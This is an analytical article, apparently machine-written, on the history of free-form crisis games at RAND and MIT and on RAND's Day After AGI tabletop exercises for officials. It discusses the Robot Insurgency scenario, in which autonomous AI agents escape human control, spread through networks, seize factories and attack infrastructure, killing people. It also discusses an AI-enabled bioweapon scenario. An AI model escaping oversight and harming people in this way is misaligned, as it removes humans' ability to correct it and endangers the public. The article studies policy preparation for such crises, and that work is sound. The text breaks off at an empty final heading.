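# The Cold War crisis game format in AGI tabletop exercises

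## How a free-form crisis game works

In a crisis game, groups of people act as governments or other bodies in a conflict and decide what those bodies would do in an imagined emergency. A free-form game has as few formal rules as possible. Teams write their actions in plain text, and umpires judge the results. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute then funded by the US Air Force, and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the format in the 1950s and early 1960s to study confrontations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Organisers of exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI) now use much of this format. One common definition of AGI is AI that does every intellectual task at least as well as a human. These organisers usually call their events tabletop exercises, a wider term for any discussion-based rehearsal of a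 crisis, with or without opposing teams. RAND also has a shorter format, the Day After exercise, in which one group advises a government on a crisis that worsens between turns.

The founders had several uses in mind. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) reviewed five years of work at RAND and said the games could be used to teach, to test a strategy before real events did, and to find problems that deserve research. Lincoln Bloomfield, an MIT political scientist and former State Department official, discussed similar uses in *Political Gaming* (1959), a talk to the US Army War College. He reported that most people involved saw the clearest success in teaching. The value for research and planning was more controversial, and he thought prediction was the boldest claim. He cited a 1956 RAND game that featured a split within NATO over the use of force against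 Nasser's Egypt shortly before the press reported one, and MIT students who in 1958 foresaw the revolt of French settlers and soldiers in Algeria, which their umpires had doubted was plausible. But he didn't say how many predictions had failed, so these examples don't show how reliably the games predict events.

Bloomfield's better argument was that a game adds "exposure to the antagonistic will of another", which a conversation among experts lacks. Experts around a conference table can work on a problem together, but in a game they also face someone who acts on quite different assumptions and does not wait to be persuaded.

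### Origins at RAND and MIT

Political gaming is older than RAND. Bloomfield told his audience that the German army's academy had held large joint military and political games from the early 1930s, with politicians, businessmen and propaganda officials among the players. He also said that in the summer of 1941 a Japanese institute gamed the attack on the United States.

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) uses archival records to trace RAND's own games to a dispute between RAND's mathematicians and its Social Science Division. The mathematicians built a "Cold War Game" with fixed rules. Its players jointly managed nineteen countries, each with a simple economy of five commodities. According to the game's damage table, the target of a hydrogen bomb lost half its capital and 30 per cent of its population in the basic case. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, wanted political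 experts to help set up the model and supply its data, but not to use their intuition while it ran. The Social Science Division objected that the political model was unrealistic and that it still depended on the mathematicians' judgement, which was hidden in their choice of variables.

So the social scientists made a rival game, which Herbert Goldhamer sketched in a 1954 paper. He, Hans Speier and their colleagues played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two lasted a few days each. The third took four weeks in the summer of 1955, with a dozen RAND staff spending about half their time on it. The fourth took up all of April 1956, and three senior Foreign Service officers joined the RAND specialists almost full time. Teams played the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe. Most had to act as they believed the government they represented would really act,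 but the American team could pursue whatever strategy it judged best. This let the social scientists try out a range of US policies against a realistic opponent.

Andrew Marshall and Paul Kecskemeti wrote down the rules, which contain most of the later format. A player submits each move in writing, gives it a date inside the game, and states who should learn of it. A referee checks whether the player's government could really make the move, and may overrule the player's wishes about secrecy. In play, the referees used this power to leak part of a move, or misinformation about it, to the other side. A separate group called Nature supplied events that no government controls, such as a famine, the death of a leader or a technical breakthrough. Modern organisers would call these injects, their term for new information or events they introduce during play. The referee could also return the game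 to an earlier move and try a different one. After play, everybody discussed the strategies.

William Jones worked on games at RAND from the mid-1950s and drew on that experience for his manual *On Free-Form Gaming* (Jones, 1985). He credits a different founder, the economist Thomas Schelling, with first developing the free-form game, and describes himself as "playing some small role". According to Jones, it began as a political-military crisis game because its makers thought the war games of the day paid too little attention to politics and earlier political games neglected military force.

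The two accounts can mostly be reconciled, because Jones takes it for granted that there were earlier political games. He does not say whose they were, but the Social Science Division's are the obvious candidates, and his bibliography lists Goldhamer and Speier's article. Most likely, the division worked out the written moves, the referees and the closing discussion, and Schelling then made armed force central to a short, intense crisis. The evidence that the division came first is stronger, since Goldhamer and Speier cite internal papers that begin in 1954, while Jones was recalling events from thirty years earlier in which he had taken part. Jones may also be a little hard on his predecessors. Goldhamer had wanted to treat strategy as an inseparable mixture of the military and the political, and two physicists, Herman Kahn and Arnold Kramish, advised the players in the fourth round. Still,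 the episodes Emery recounts are mostly about the troubles of an alliance: a Soviet team that avoided dramatic aggression, NATO members unwilling to pay for weapons they did not believe in, and a French team that exasperated the Americans.

The political game moved from RAND to MIT when W. P. Davison took leave from RAND to teach at MIT and ran one there. Bloomfield learned of it, and Kecskemeti then helped him direct a game. That exercise, later known as POLEX I, took place in September 1958 at Endicott House in Dedham, Massachusetts, with ten teams and a crisis that began with a coup against the Polish regime. In *The Political Exercise*, Bloomfield (1961) called the division's pioneer work "invaluable to us".

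The Pentagon took up the MIT version in 1961. In March of that year, Bloomfield reported that some of the armed services' schools found the scenarios in their limited war games politically inadequate and thought purely military exercises were poor preparation for crisis diplomacy.

The format has had a reputation for restraint since the two early RAND games. Players in the mathematicians' game went to nuclear war more than once, on one occasion as an early move, while those in the social scientists' game never did. Davison noticed that people who had called for bold policies in print became cautious when they were responsible for the decisions, even in a game. The political scientist Reid Pauly examined 26 later games in MIT's records for 1958 to 1972 and found that two crossed the nuclear threshold. Emery attributes the restraint to realism, which made the players feel the weight of their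 decisions. This is a reasonable guess, but comparing the two RAND games cannot establish it, because they also differed in players, rules and length. Emery concedes that nobody knows why the mathematicians' players were so quick to attack. Pauly's explanation puts more emphasis on deterrence, practicality and concern for reputation.

### One cycle of play

The standard game in Jones's manual has two playing teams, usually called Red and Blue, and a control group. Each playing team acts as the leadership of a country, company or other body. The control group, or Control, is made up of umpires who present situations, play every actor without a team, and decide what the moves lead to. (The term is unrelated to AI control or to the untreated group in a medical trial.) A game director is responsible for the game's substance and reads every message between rooms before it is delivered.

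Each team starts with an initiating scenario, which describes its situation and how it arose, and a fact book, which lists the forces and other instruments that it and its opponent can use. The scenario should pose a problem with at least two apparent solutions, and preferably a dilemma in which every solution has a drawback, because a problem with only one sensible answer makes poor use of the players. Jones recommends that the organisers play a shortened version among themselves beforehand to find flaws. He also wants the joint opening meeting kept short and confined to procedure, since a spoken briefing on the whole situation would tell Red too much about what Blue is facing.

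The teams then go to separate rooms and do not discuss the game elsewhere until the last move is in. Three or four people are enough for a team, and in teams of more than about fifteen, some members hardly contribute. If the crisis involves both military and diplomatic issues, each team needs expertise in both. Jones would also include at least one non-expert to challenge what the specialists take for granted.

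A move period follows, called a turn in most modern exercises. This is the block of real time in which a team discusses the situation and decides its actions. Jones allows three to four hours for it. Game time, the date and hour inside the scenario, stops while the players talk. A team that wants more information can ask Control, which supplies it if a real government would have had it by then.

At the end of the period, both teams hand in their moves at the same time. A move is a written document that contains orders to the agencies and forces under the team's command, any public statements or private messages to other actors, and contingent moves, which are instructions to act only if some foreseen event occurs. Teams need contingent moves because game time may advance by hours or days before the players next meet, and they cannot otherwise respond to events in between. A team may order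 an attack, but may not write that the attack succeeds. It should also tell Control what it intends, even though the same people are playing the neighbouring countries, because umpires who do not understand a plan will misjudge its results.

Control now adjudicates, meaning it decides what the players' moves bring about. In other kinds of exercise, the organisers adjudicate by fixed rules, dice or a computer model. In Jones's format, Control uses judgement, within constraints he sets. The outcome must seem plausible to the players, but Control need not pick the most likely one and may choose another if it keeps the teams working on the problem under study. Jones advises against random draws, even where someone could calculate the odds. Control must never give orders to a team's forces, which players resent more than bad luck. A member of Control sits in each team's room, forbidden to speak,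 to help the umpires read hasty and ambiguous papers correctly.

These constraints limit what anyone can infer from a result. In the game, a fleet gets through or a ceasefire holds because several umpires found that outcome credible and useful, so the result is not an estimate of how often fleets get through. The game does record what informed people chose to do once they had to accept the outcome.

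Control finishes by choosing a new game time and describing the new situation in writing. It may move the clock forward by minutes, hours or days, but it should not skip a moment when a team would have wanted to change course. Each team receives its own description, containing only what its leadership would probably know, so Red and Blue start the next period with different and partly mistaken pictures of the same events. Control's work takes another three or four hours, and a game usually has three or four cycles, so it fills several days.

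The last stage is the debrief, a discussion after play that Cold War authors call the critique or post-mortem. The director goes through the moves in order and explains why Control withheld certain facts or ruled as it did. The Red and Blue leaders then describe how events looked from their rooms. After that, the participants discuss which problems would also arise in reality, leaving complaints about procedure to the end.

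Organisers can vary nearly all of this. At RAND, Averch and Lavin's *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (1964) compared the effects of different game structures. Jones discusses several variations and the drawbacks of each. If teams move alternately rather than at the same time, each can respond to the other's last action, but half the players are always waiting. Extra teams bring in more actors, but each one adds to Control's work, and Jones puts the practical maximum at four. A single playing team needs the fewest resources and suits a problem that lies mainly on one side, but Control then both plays the opponent and judges the contest, and the players may come to feel manipulated. Jones is also wary of single-move games, because people may choose differently when they know they will not have to live with the consequences.

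### POLEX II, September 1960

MIT's second exercise, POLEX II, was among the early games to divide play into strict periods. Play in POLEX I had been continuous. Players acting as foreign ministers walked in and out of one another's offices and carried on several negotiations at once, faster than any real minister could. For POLEX II, Bloomfield cut the number of teams from ten to two and stopped all direct contact between them.

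The crisis was a revolt against a pro-Western government in an unnamed developing country. The rebels wanted an end to corruption and foreign interference, and had no important Communist backing at the start. Their leader had approached the American ambassador before the fighting but received no support. When the fighting began, the Soviet Union immediately backed him, and the government declared the revolt a Soviet conspiracy and asked Washington for help. The game's events began exactly one year in the future, on 14 September 1961, and a ten-page background paper described the world as fundamentally unchanged.

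Seven people played the Soviet leadership and seven the American. Each team had a chairman, a military adviser and a rapporteur, and the players decided how to divide the rest of the work. As in the RAND games, the Soviet team had to be realistic, while the American team could depart from the sitting administration's policy. The Americans were to imagine themselves as a planning board in a remote underground shelter, sending recommendations to the President whenever communications allowed. This explained why they moved only at intervals. Control consisted of two umpires and five consultants: two specialists on the region, one on the Soviet Union and China, a generalist and a military adviser. Bloomfield, the game director, occasionally stood in as a third umpire. The Soviet team wrote on red paper, the American team on blue and Control on white.

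| Day | Playing teams | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | Briefing at 9 am; first move by 3 pm | Rest of the afternoon, into dinner |
| Thursday, morning | Second move, 9 am to lunch | Lunch to 3 pm |
| Thursday, afternoon | Third move, 3 pm to 5:30 pm | Dinner; thirty days pass in game time before the next move |
| Friday | Fourth move, 9 am through lunch | Afternoon |
| Saturday | Critique, 9:30 am to 1 pm | Critique, with the teams |

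If a team made a decision during its period that would change the whole situation, such as sending troops into action, the umpires told the other side immediately. They reported all other decisions at the end of the period.

The military advisers were an experiment in combining diplomacy and fighting in one exercise, which designers had struggled to do. Political games tended to stop when a war began, and war games barely touched the politics. Bloomfield chose three officers, one for each team and one for Control, who would agree to meet if hostilities broke out and quickly estimate the position after one day, three days and so on. The politicians could then continue from there. The organisers had feared that officers would refuse to judge on so little data, but they did not refuse. Both umpires thought the arrangement was the critical element in the game's success.

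The organisers wanted to study how military force is used or withheld in an intensifying crisis, but after three moves both teams were still avoiding a confrontation. Overnight, before the fourth move, the umpires moved the clock forward thirty days. On Friday morning each side found that its position had eroded so much that it had to at least consider sending forces of its own. The players considered this, and the game ended with hostilities.

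One umpire maintained afterwards that he and his colleagues had accelerated the crisis rather than invented it. Bloomfield partly agreed, since with evening sessions the players could have fitted in six or seven moves and might have reached a crisis on their own. He also conceded that the umpires were free to intervene as they did only because the teams had neglected to write detailed contingency plans, which Control would otherwise have had to respect. Several players found the jump useful. Others complained that it made the game feel less real and should have come with a new situation paper, and some thought such a crisis would take much longer than thirty days to develop. The umpires came close to breaking Jones's later standard, because a month is ample time for a government to change its mind. They did follow his other rule, since they changed the situation but left the decision about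 troops to the teams. But POLEX II is not evidence that a revolt of this kind draws in the superpowers, because two teams of experienced people, left to themselves for three moves, had steered away from it.

Of the 14 participants who commented on the separate move periods in Bloomfield's questionnaire, 12 called them constructive. One said that they weakened the sense of reality, and another, for the same reason, advised against using them in teaching. The participants divided evenly on whether to formalise play further. Some thought that the research would improve if teams concentrated on strategy and stated their reactions instead of acting them out. The rest feared that more streamlining would kill the game's momentum. Bloomfield leaned towards the second view, partly because he did not want to lose the misunderstandings between the teams, which he counted among the most intriguing results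 of the exercise.

Bloomfield was more critical of the treatment of other countries. He had reduced their roles to focus attention on the two superpowers, and judged afterwards that he had gone too far. The players lacked information about the other great powers and about the region itself. The country in revolt had no team either, so its people, whose government was at stake, appeared only as Control imagined them. One suggestion was to add a third team to play that country or its neighbours. Bloomfield preferred a group of consultants, each responsible for reminding the umpires of certain countries. The consultants would have supplied the missing information without another set of players sending messages, but they would not have given the country in revolt a will of its own, which he had praised games for providing.

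Bloomfield had learned from POLEX I to let a night pass before the critique, because players come out of their roles slowly. On Saturday morning, spokesmen for the two teams explained their strategies and individual members added comments. Many players learned only then what the other side had been trying to do.

### The limits Jones states

Jones wrote his manual as a practitioner and says it is a collection of his own opinions. His main evidence for the format is that people have kept using it, which shows little more than that sponsors and players like it. He is more specific about its weaknesses, and his warnings carry some weight because he had run such games for thirty years.

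He holds that the actors must be somewhat predictable, even if experts argue about the predictions, because Control has to say how an absent country would respond and the players have to find the answer believable. If no one present has grounds for an opinion, Control can only make up the response. For the same reason, he would not let a scenario depend on the character of one leader, since the participants would only argue about how that leader would behave. The teams may consider personalities if they wish, but the scenario should be about states and organisations.

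Negotiation works badly in this format because a team speaks only at the end of a move period, which happens three or four times a game. By the time Blue's offer reaches Red, the game date and the situation have changed, and the offer may cross with a different one from Red. In Jones's usual procedure, a team writes down the most it hopes for and the least it will accept, and Control then rules on whether the team succeeds. In another procedure, each team names a negotiator, and the two step out of their roles and write an agreed account of how the talks would have gone. They then know too much to return to their teams, so they finish the game in Control.

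This weakness in bargaining comes more from stopping the clock and putting teams in separate rooms than from free-form gaming in general. At POLEX I, the ministers met face to face and bargained as much as they liked. Some of MIT's student games on Berlin consisted of little but bargaining, in meetings Bloomfield called "rather interminable." Designers who choose separate move periods give up bargaining in exchange for time to think.

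Jones considers keeping the clock running while teams deliberate on problems in which timing is critical, but generally advises against it. Real leaders under pressure have large staffs to help them, which players lack, so a running clock tends to produce careless decisions rather than realistic haste.

He recommends setting the scenario between six months and two years ahead. If it is set any sooner, the crisis that the organisers want to study has no time to develop. If it is set much later, the problems become unfamiliar to the players, who were invited for their knowledge. He thinks detailed instructions to naive players are no substitute for that knowledge, and that a game without informed participants is at best a training exercise and at worst useless. POLEX II was well within this range, set one year ahead in a world that had hardly changed. Because the upper limit depends on the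 players' expertise, two years is safe only if the world will still resemble the one they have worked in.

The last difficulty is representing large organisations. A dozen people in a room cannot reproduce the staffs, committees and rival departments through which a government reaches a decision, so a game gives a poor idea of how long a decision takes. Control could not generate all the signals and noise that reach real leaders, and the players could not absorb them if it did. As a partial remedy, Jones describes setting up subordinate teams that act as particular agencies and advise the main team. In past games, players in a "military" subteam began to give advice much like that of the real Joint Chiefs of Staff, and those in a "Foreign Service" subteam behaved like the State Department, even when all of them had received identical information. However, the subteams count towards his maximum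 of four teams, so a game with two governments and one advisory agency for each has no room for another team.

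## RAND's Day After AGI exercises for US officials

RAND's current AGI exercises descend from a shorter format than the free-form game. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) write that the exercises "drew inspiration" from RAND's Day After method, and they refer readers to chapter 12 of *New Challenges, New Tools for Defense Decisionmaking* (RAND, 2003) for a fuller account. The method was about ten years old when that book was published.

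### The Day After method

The US Air Force sponsored the first Day After study, on the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. In *"The Day After..." Study*, Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) wanted to find out how the people who help make defence policy in Washington thought about the problem, and considered several methods. A literature review would have covered only the small part of that community that publishes. Interviews would have taken too long. They could not draw a random sample for a questionnaire, the answers would have depended on the wording, and percentages would have suggested more precision than they could claim.

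The researchers also considered a two-sided game, with one group playing the United States and another a new nuclear power. This would have made participants test their views against a concrete situation and against each other. But individual games might have gone in different directions, making it hard to compare the groups' decisions. Running the games would also have taken much of the researchers' time and distracted them from watching the players. So they chose exercises that resembled case studies, in which successive groups dealt with the same written crisis.

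This choice shows how far the method draws on free-form games. Its designers knew the two-sided game and left out its central feature, the opponent. That also removed most of the control group's work, since umpires no longer had clashing moves to adjudicate. The designers kept the imagined emergency, the group of people acting as officials, and the answer in plain language. A free-form game has all of these, but the designers could as easily have taken them from real government meetings. Smith and colleagues cite none of the Cold War texts on gaming. The AGI exercises therefore have a documented source in the nuclear study, while any link to the games of the 1950s rests on resemblance and a shared institution. The resemblance is close in one respect, because the American players in POLEX II also imagined that they were sending recommendations to a President who was not in the room.

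Each exercise in the nuclear study had three steps. In "The Day Of", a group of 6 to 12 people learned of a critical change in the nuclear situation, such as a country brandishing a weapon. They played the President's senior advisers, meeting just before a session of the National Security Council (NSC), the President's main forum for security decisions. In "The Day After", someone had used a nuclear weapon in the same crisis. In "The Day Before", the group went back months or years and considered which policies would make the crisis less likely or limit the harm. After each step, the group wrote a decision memo to the President.

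"The Day Before" is the most distinctive part of the method. Participants finished a Day After exercise by writing a policy for the present, just after seeing how the future might unfold, whereas a free-form game ends with a debrief.

Millot and colleagues compared results across four scenarios, which involved 239 people, some of them in more than one exercise. When the scenario had the Soviet Union losing central control of its arsenal, or two newly armed South Asian states fighting a nuclear war, participants saw no vital American interest immediately at risk, and most were inclined, unhappily, to stay out. When a nuclear-armed opponent threatened American interests in the Middle East or attacked an ally in Korea, the dominant view favoured military engagement, preferably without nuclear weapons. The researchers made no statistical claims, because they had deliberately chosen participants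 with a range of views and positions, but they believed they had identified the main schools of thought in Washington.

In *Strategic Information Warfare*, Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) later applied the method to attacks through computer networks, a subject then new to most policymakers. In their scenario, set around the year 2000, Iran supports a Saudi opposition group trying to overthrow the monarchy. When Washington sends forces to the Gulf, Iran and its Saudi allies attack through the networks that both governments depend on. The researchers also considered crises in China, Russia and Mexico, but chose the Gulf because they expected senior participants to find it credible and because they could reuse a structure they had already tested. They admitted deliberately packing the more severe network threats they knew of into one short period.

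RAND ran this exercise six times in the first half of 1995 and revised it along the way. More than 170 people took part, from RAND colleagues in the early tests to four-star officers and chief executives later on. One idea the players liked was a "minimum essential information infrastructure", the smallest mixture of systems, laws and incentives that would keep the country functioning under attack. Many of them were unsure how anyone could build it. Their approval is evidence that officials would welcome such a scheme, but the idea came from the exercise's designers, not the players. The same caution applies to the AGI exercises, where the organisers also supply options for the group to discuss.

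### Two hours as the Principals Committee

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI runs the exercises under the name Infinite Potential. Smith and colleagues doubt that the US government can deal with the effects of AGI mainly by making policy in advance, because those effects could be so large and their form is so uncertain. They expect policy to develop in response to crises and specific incidents, and the exercises are meant to help the government prepare for these. The researchers want to know which issues people try to settle in a crisis, which capabilities they wish they had, and which playbooks, or plans for a type of emergency, to write and test beforehand.

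An exercise lasts two hours and has ten to sixteen participants, who do not need to prepare. In the Robot Insurgency runs, they acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level NSC members meeting without the President. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor, who had convened the meeting. Participants represented the interests and responsibilities of their assigned offices, but were not bound by them and did not have to imitate a real officeholder. In some other exercises, participants have no assigned roles and rely on their own experience.

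In turn 1, an expert briefs the group on intelligence reports and public information about an unfolding crisis, and participants can ask questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of objectives, options and likely consequences. The group considers courses of action drawn up by its members' fictional staffs and recommends a way forward to the President. In turn 2, the crisis changes direction, usually for the worse, and the group has another briefing and discussion. At the end, the facilitator asks the group how its first response looks in hindsight. In some runs, participants also "backcast", or consider what somebody could have done before the crisis to prevent it or reduce the damage. This corresponds to the old "Day Before" step, which was a standard part of the method until RAND made it optional.

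The events are set 12 to 18 months in the future, within the range Jones recommended. The organisers tell participants to assume that technology and world politics have not changed much.

| | Free-form game (Jones) | Day After nuclear study | Day After AGI exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Usually two opposing teams | One group of 6 to 12 advisers to the President | One group of 10 to 16, often as the Principals Committee |
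| What the players produce | Orders, messages and contingent moves | A decision memo after each step | Recommendations to the President, in discussion |
| Where the next situation comes from | Umpires judge the moves | The next step of the scenario | The next turn of the scenario |
| Work on prevention | At most, part of the debrief | "The Day Before", in every exercise | Backcasting, in some runs |

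No team plays China or any other country in these exercises. Jones recommended a single team for one-sided questions, and RAND's questions are one-sided because they concern what the US government would lack in a crisis. He worried that players in single-team games may resent an umpire who is also their opponent.

RAND's organisers mostly avoid this by writing the scenario for both turns beforehand, so they make no rulings for players to quarrel with. But then players' choices have no consequences in the game, which was Jones's worry about single-move games. A committee that recommends military pressure on China in turn 1 gets the same turn 2 as a committee that recommends waiting. The question about hindsight partly makes up for this, because players learn that they may have been wrong, but they never have to deal with what their mistake would have caused.

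The missing opponent matters more for some questions than for others. Without one, a group can still discover that it has no list of the country's vulnerable power stations, but it cannot find out whether Beijing would believe an American explanation or accept an offer of help. However much American officials disagree with one another, they do not supply the antagonist Bloomfield valued in games.

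Smith and colleagues keep the exercise light so that many different kinds of people can take part. Nobody knows how AGI will affect the country, so they want to draw on varied experience, and a two-hour session without preparation is easy to repeat. This is a good argument if the aim is to compile a list of concerns. Treasury and intelligence officials will probably worry about different things, and both are more likely to give up two hours than the four days that POLEX II took. But so short a session is less suited to learning what a well-informed group would decide. Jones allowed three to four hours for a single move period, while RAND's exercise fits both turns, with their briefings and questions, into two hours. That leaves a group less than an hour to discuss each recommendation.

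### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs. Smith and colleagues chose the subject because AI-enabled cyberattacks and the loss of control over powerful AI are both common topics in national security discussions, and because the two risks are connected. An AI agent that escaped human control would have to act through computer networks, at least at first.

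Participants from the government came from the intelligence agencies and the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce. The former officials included deputy secretaries from several administrations. RAND looked first for people whose current or last office worked on AI policy, then added agencies that AGI might affect, and followed up recommendations and expressions of interest. The analysts came from RAND, universities and other research organisations. The four groups differed a great deal:

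| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts and 17 were current or former officials. Only the fourth run consisted entirely of people with government experience, and in the third, nine of the twelve participants were junior analysts. The results therefore do not show how the US government would behave. Points that came up in all four runs deserve more attention than those that came up once, because they occurred to both officials and junior analysts. Even so, most participants were already interested in AI, and a real Principals Committee might include several members who were not.

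Turn 1 takes place in late 2025 or early 2026. A huge cyberattack has struck computer-controlled machines and infrastructure, including driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world. The government is struggling to find out who is responsible, and the committee has to decide how to respond in the meantime and how to prevent further attacks. Its options include shutting down digital systems and taking military action against states that may be implicated.

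A week later in game time, the committee meets again and learns that autonomous AI agents that nobody controls carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to act on their own, for example by taking over factories. Their motives are unknown and they do not communicate. The committee reviews its earlier recommendations and discusses what to do now.

All four groups spent part of turn 1 trying to work out who was behind the attack, because the US response depended on the answer. If it was China, the participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would also forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a terrorist group, the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI agent, the United States would need China's cooperation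 very quickly to lock down networks before the agent spread further. The participants saw that these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

Some of the emphasis on attribution comes from the design. The organisers withheld the attacker's identity in turn 1 and first asked the groups to decide how to respond without knowing it, so the groups unsurprisingly discussed attribution. Their finding that the main responses were incompatible is more informative, because they could have concluded that a government's first steps would be much the same whoever had attacked. They did identify some measures that would suit any attacker, which they called no-regret options: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised,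 and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. But these measures are defensive and don't settle what to do about the attacker.

Attribution had also been a problem in the 1995 exercises. Molander and colleagues warned that the United States might not know when an attack was under way, who was attacking or how, and that a President who asked would not accept "we don't know" as an answer. When RAND returned to the question thirty years later with a new kind of attacker, participants still did not think the government could trace such an attack fast enough. The two sets of exercises do not independently confirm each other, because the organisers of both wrote scenarios that made attribution difficult.

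The 1995 players broadly agreed that dramatic measures such as shutting down a whole infrastructure would not work as a defence, and some doubted that it was even possible in a crisis. The 2025 participants shared the doubts about a wide-scale shutdown, but all four groups wanted to switch off the machines most at risk and disconnect critical infrastructure before the attacker reached it. One likely reason for this difference is that in Robot Insurgency the machines themselves are dangerous and the attacker can operate from inside them.

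The participants found that they did not know what to switch off, because they did not know which systems were in use or which were vulnerable. With nothing better to go on, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. They also realised that the government would need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad. Some participants suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, because an attacker who had taken over the software could disable any other kind. In two runs that included backcasting, participants raised concerns about security and civil rights, and questioned whether the government could work with so many manufacturers.

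Participants in every run also said that if they could not tell whether more attacks were coming, they would favour more aggressive responses and put more weight on prevention, even where it was disruptive. They knew that emergency measures would have serious economic and social effects, but could not estimate them. This contrasts with the caution that Davison noticed in RAND's early games, although the comparison is loose because the players in those games faced a human opponent who could retaliate, while these participants were dealing with an attack that had already killed people.

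In turn 2, every group wanted to counterattack, but none was sure how. Ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Participants wanted to capture copies of the AI model and study them quickly, and to establish who had built or owned the agents and whether the attack was an accident. They noted that most people with the skills for such work are employed by private companies, so the government might need a standing arrangement with AI developers. They also wanted to understand what the agents were trying to achieve and how to communicate with them. RAND kept the agents silent, so no umpire had to invent their replies, as one would have in a free-form game. Jones thought that Control should not play actors whose behaviour no one in the room could predict.

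All four groups also asked for backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care, and for a back channel to Beijing that officials would set up before any crisis. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the world's telephone and data networks, so the government would need a separate, trusted way to communicate before it could coordinate anything. Nearly every other proposal, including shutdowns, coalitions and public appeals, relies on working communications. The other three groups did not raise this problem, which supports RAND's argument for repeating the exercise with different people.

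Several of the plans participants asked for would be hard to carry out together. They wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis, but also wanted China's cooperation against the agents. They wanted to disconnect data centres, but at least some people in every run wanted a plan to continue AI research during the attack because they thought the defence would need AI too. The two groups that discussed public messaging could not agree on what to ask of civilians. Some participants favoured a kind of civil defence in which people might destroy dangerous machines, while others feared vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed and make the crisis worse. A longer exercise could have made the groups choose between these aims or shown which failed first.

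Smith and colleagues intend to make later versions more demanding. Participants may start with the means to trace the attack quickly, or in a country that has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. They may also receive a finished playbook to criticise. These would be better tests than the first four runs, in which participants could ask for any capability without giving up another. If a group that knows the attacker's identity in turn 1 still cannot agree on a response, attribution mattered less than the first groups believed.

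### Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift and the wider series

Robot Insurgency is one of nine scenarios that RAND had used by about October 2025. In a post introducing the first published report of the series, Rich Girven, a member of the RAND team, reported 52 runs in the past year and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that averages 13 or 14 players per run. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, an undated and presumably later page, there have now been hundreds of runs, and the games are also for industry leaders, academics and international partners. The reports on Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift together cover 20 of these runs. Girven also listed Cyber Surprise among the scenarios due to have reports.

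That first report, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), describes six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario. In turn 1, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within twelve months. In turn 2, a leading American AI company says it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the US government for direct support.

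Participants first had to decide whether to believe either claim. The Chinese timetable assumed AGI was achievable within a year, and the American company had an obvious interest in saying it had succeeded. The groups wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself and to have an established framework for dealing with companies that develop advanced AI. They also debated what was holding these companies back. Many recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some proposed giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified government data.

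Participants disagreed mainly about what a country gains by reaching AGI first. Those who thought the first country would have a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out in time only by bypassing its normal procedures. How much time they thought was left depended on what they took "AGI" to mean. Participants' views of the advantage also determined how seriously they considered measures that would help American developers but make relations with China less stable.

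Participants also differed on whether to worry more about falling behind China or about threats to humanity. Those more worried about China wanted to slow its progress or speed up America's, while those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. These findings show which beliefs lead to which policy, so they can help a government see what it would need to find out before choosing, but they don't measure how much support each policy has among officials. The exercise also could not test the key assumption on either side. Supporters of acceleration assumed that China would not respond in a way that cancelled the gain, and supporters of an understanding assumed that China would agree to one and keep to it. In a two-sided game, a team playing China would have answered both proposals, even if its answers were only informed guesses.

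Viral Uplift has the most reported runs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. "Uplift" usually means the help that an AI model gives to someone who wants to do harm. In the scenario, an accident releases a virus designed with AI and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

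Some participants saw AI as a force multiplier that made a familiar danger worse, while others thought it had changed the nature of biological threats altogether. They also disagreed about whether the government would achieve more by restricting AI models or by focusing on the people who might misuse them. Restrictions on models could hold back science and commerce, and focusing on dangerous groups requires knowing who they are. The groups also debated when the use or possession of a biological weapon should bring retaliation.

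Participants put better biological surveillance and early warning at the top of their list of capabilities. They also wanted closer monitoring of who was acquiring AI-enabled weapons, and stronger intelligence and counterintelligence. Surveillance and early warning suit a scenario that begins with the accidental release of a virus, which deterrence can't prevent. They are also useful whichever side is right about AI models, so participants could agree on them without settling their main dispute.

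## Exercises for European and Canadian governments

A German or Canadian cabinet could face a crisis caused by an AI system that it has no power to inspect, restrict or switch off, because the company behind the system is in another country. RAND Europe has used the Day After method with officials in three countries that could face such a crisis. At a workshop in Ottawa, officials and researchers instead spent a day discussing several possible futures.

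### FlowGPT in Germany, the Netherlands and France

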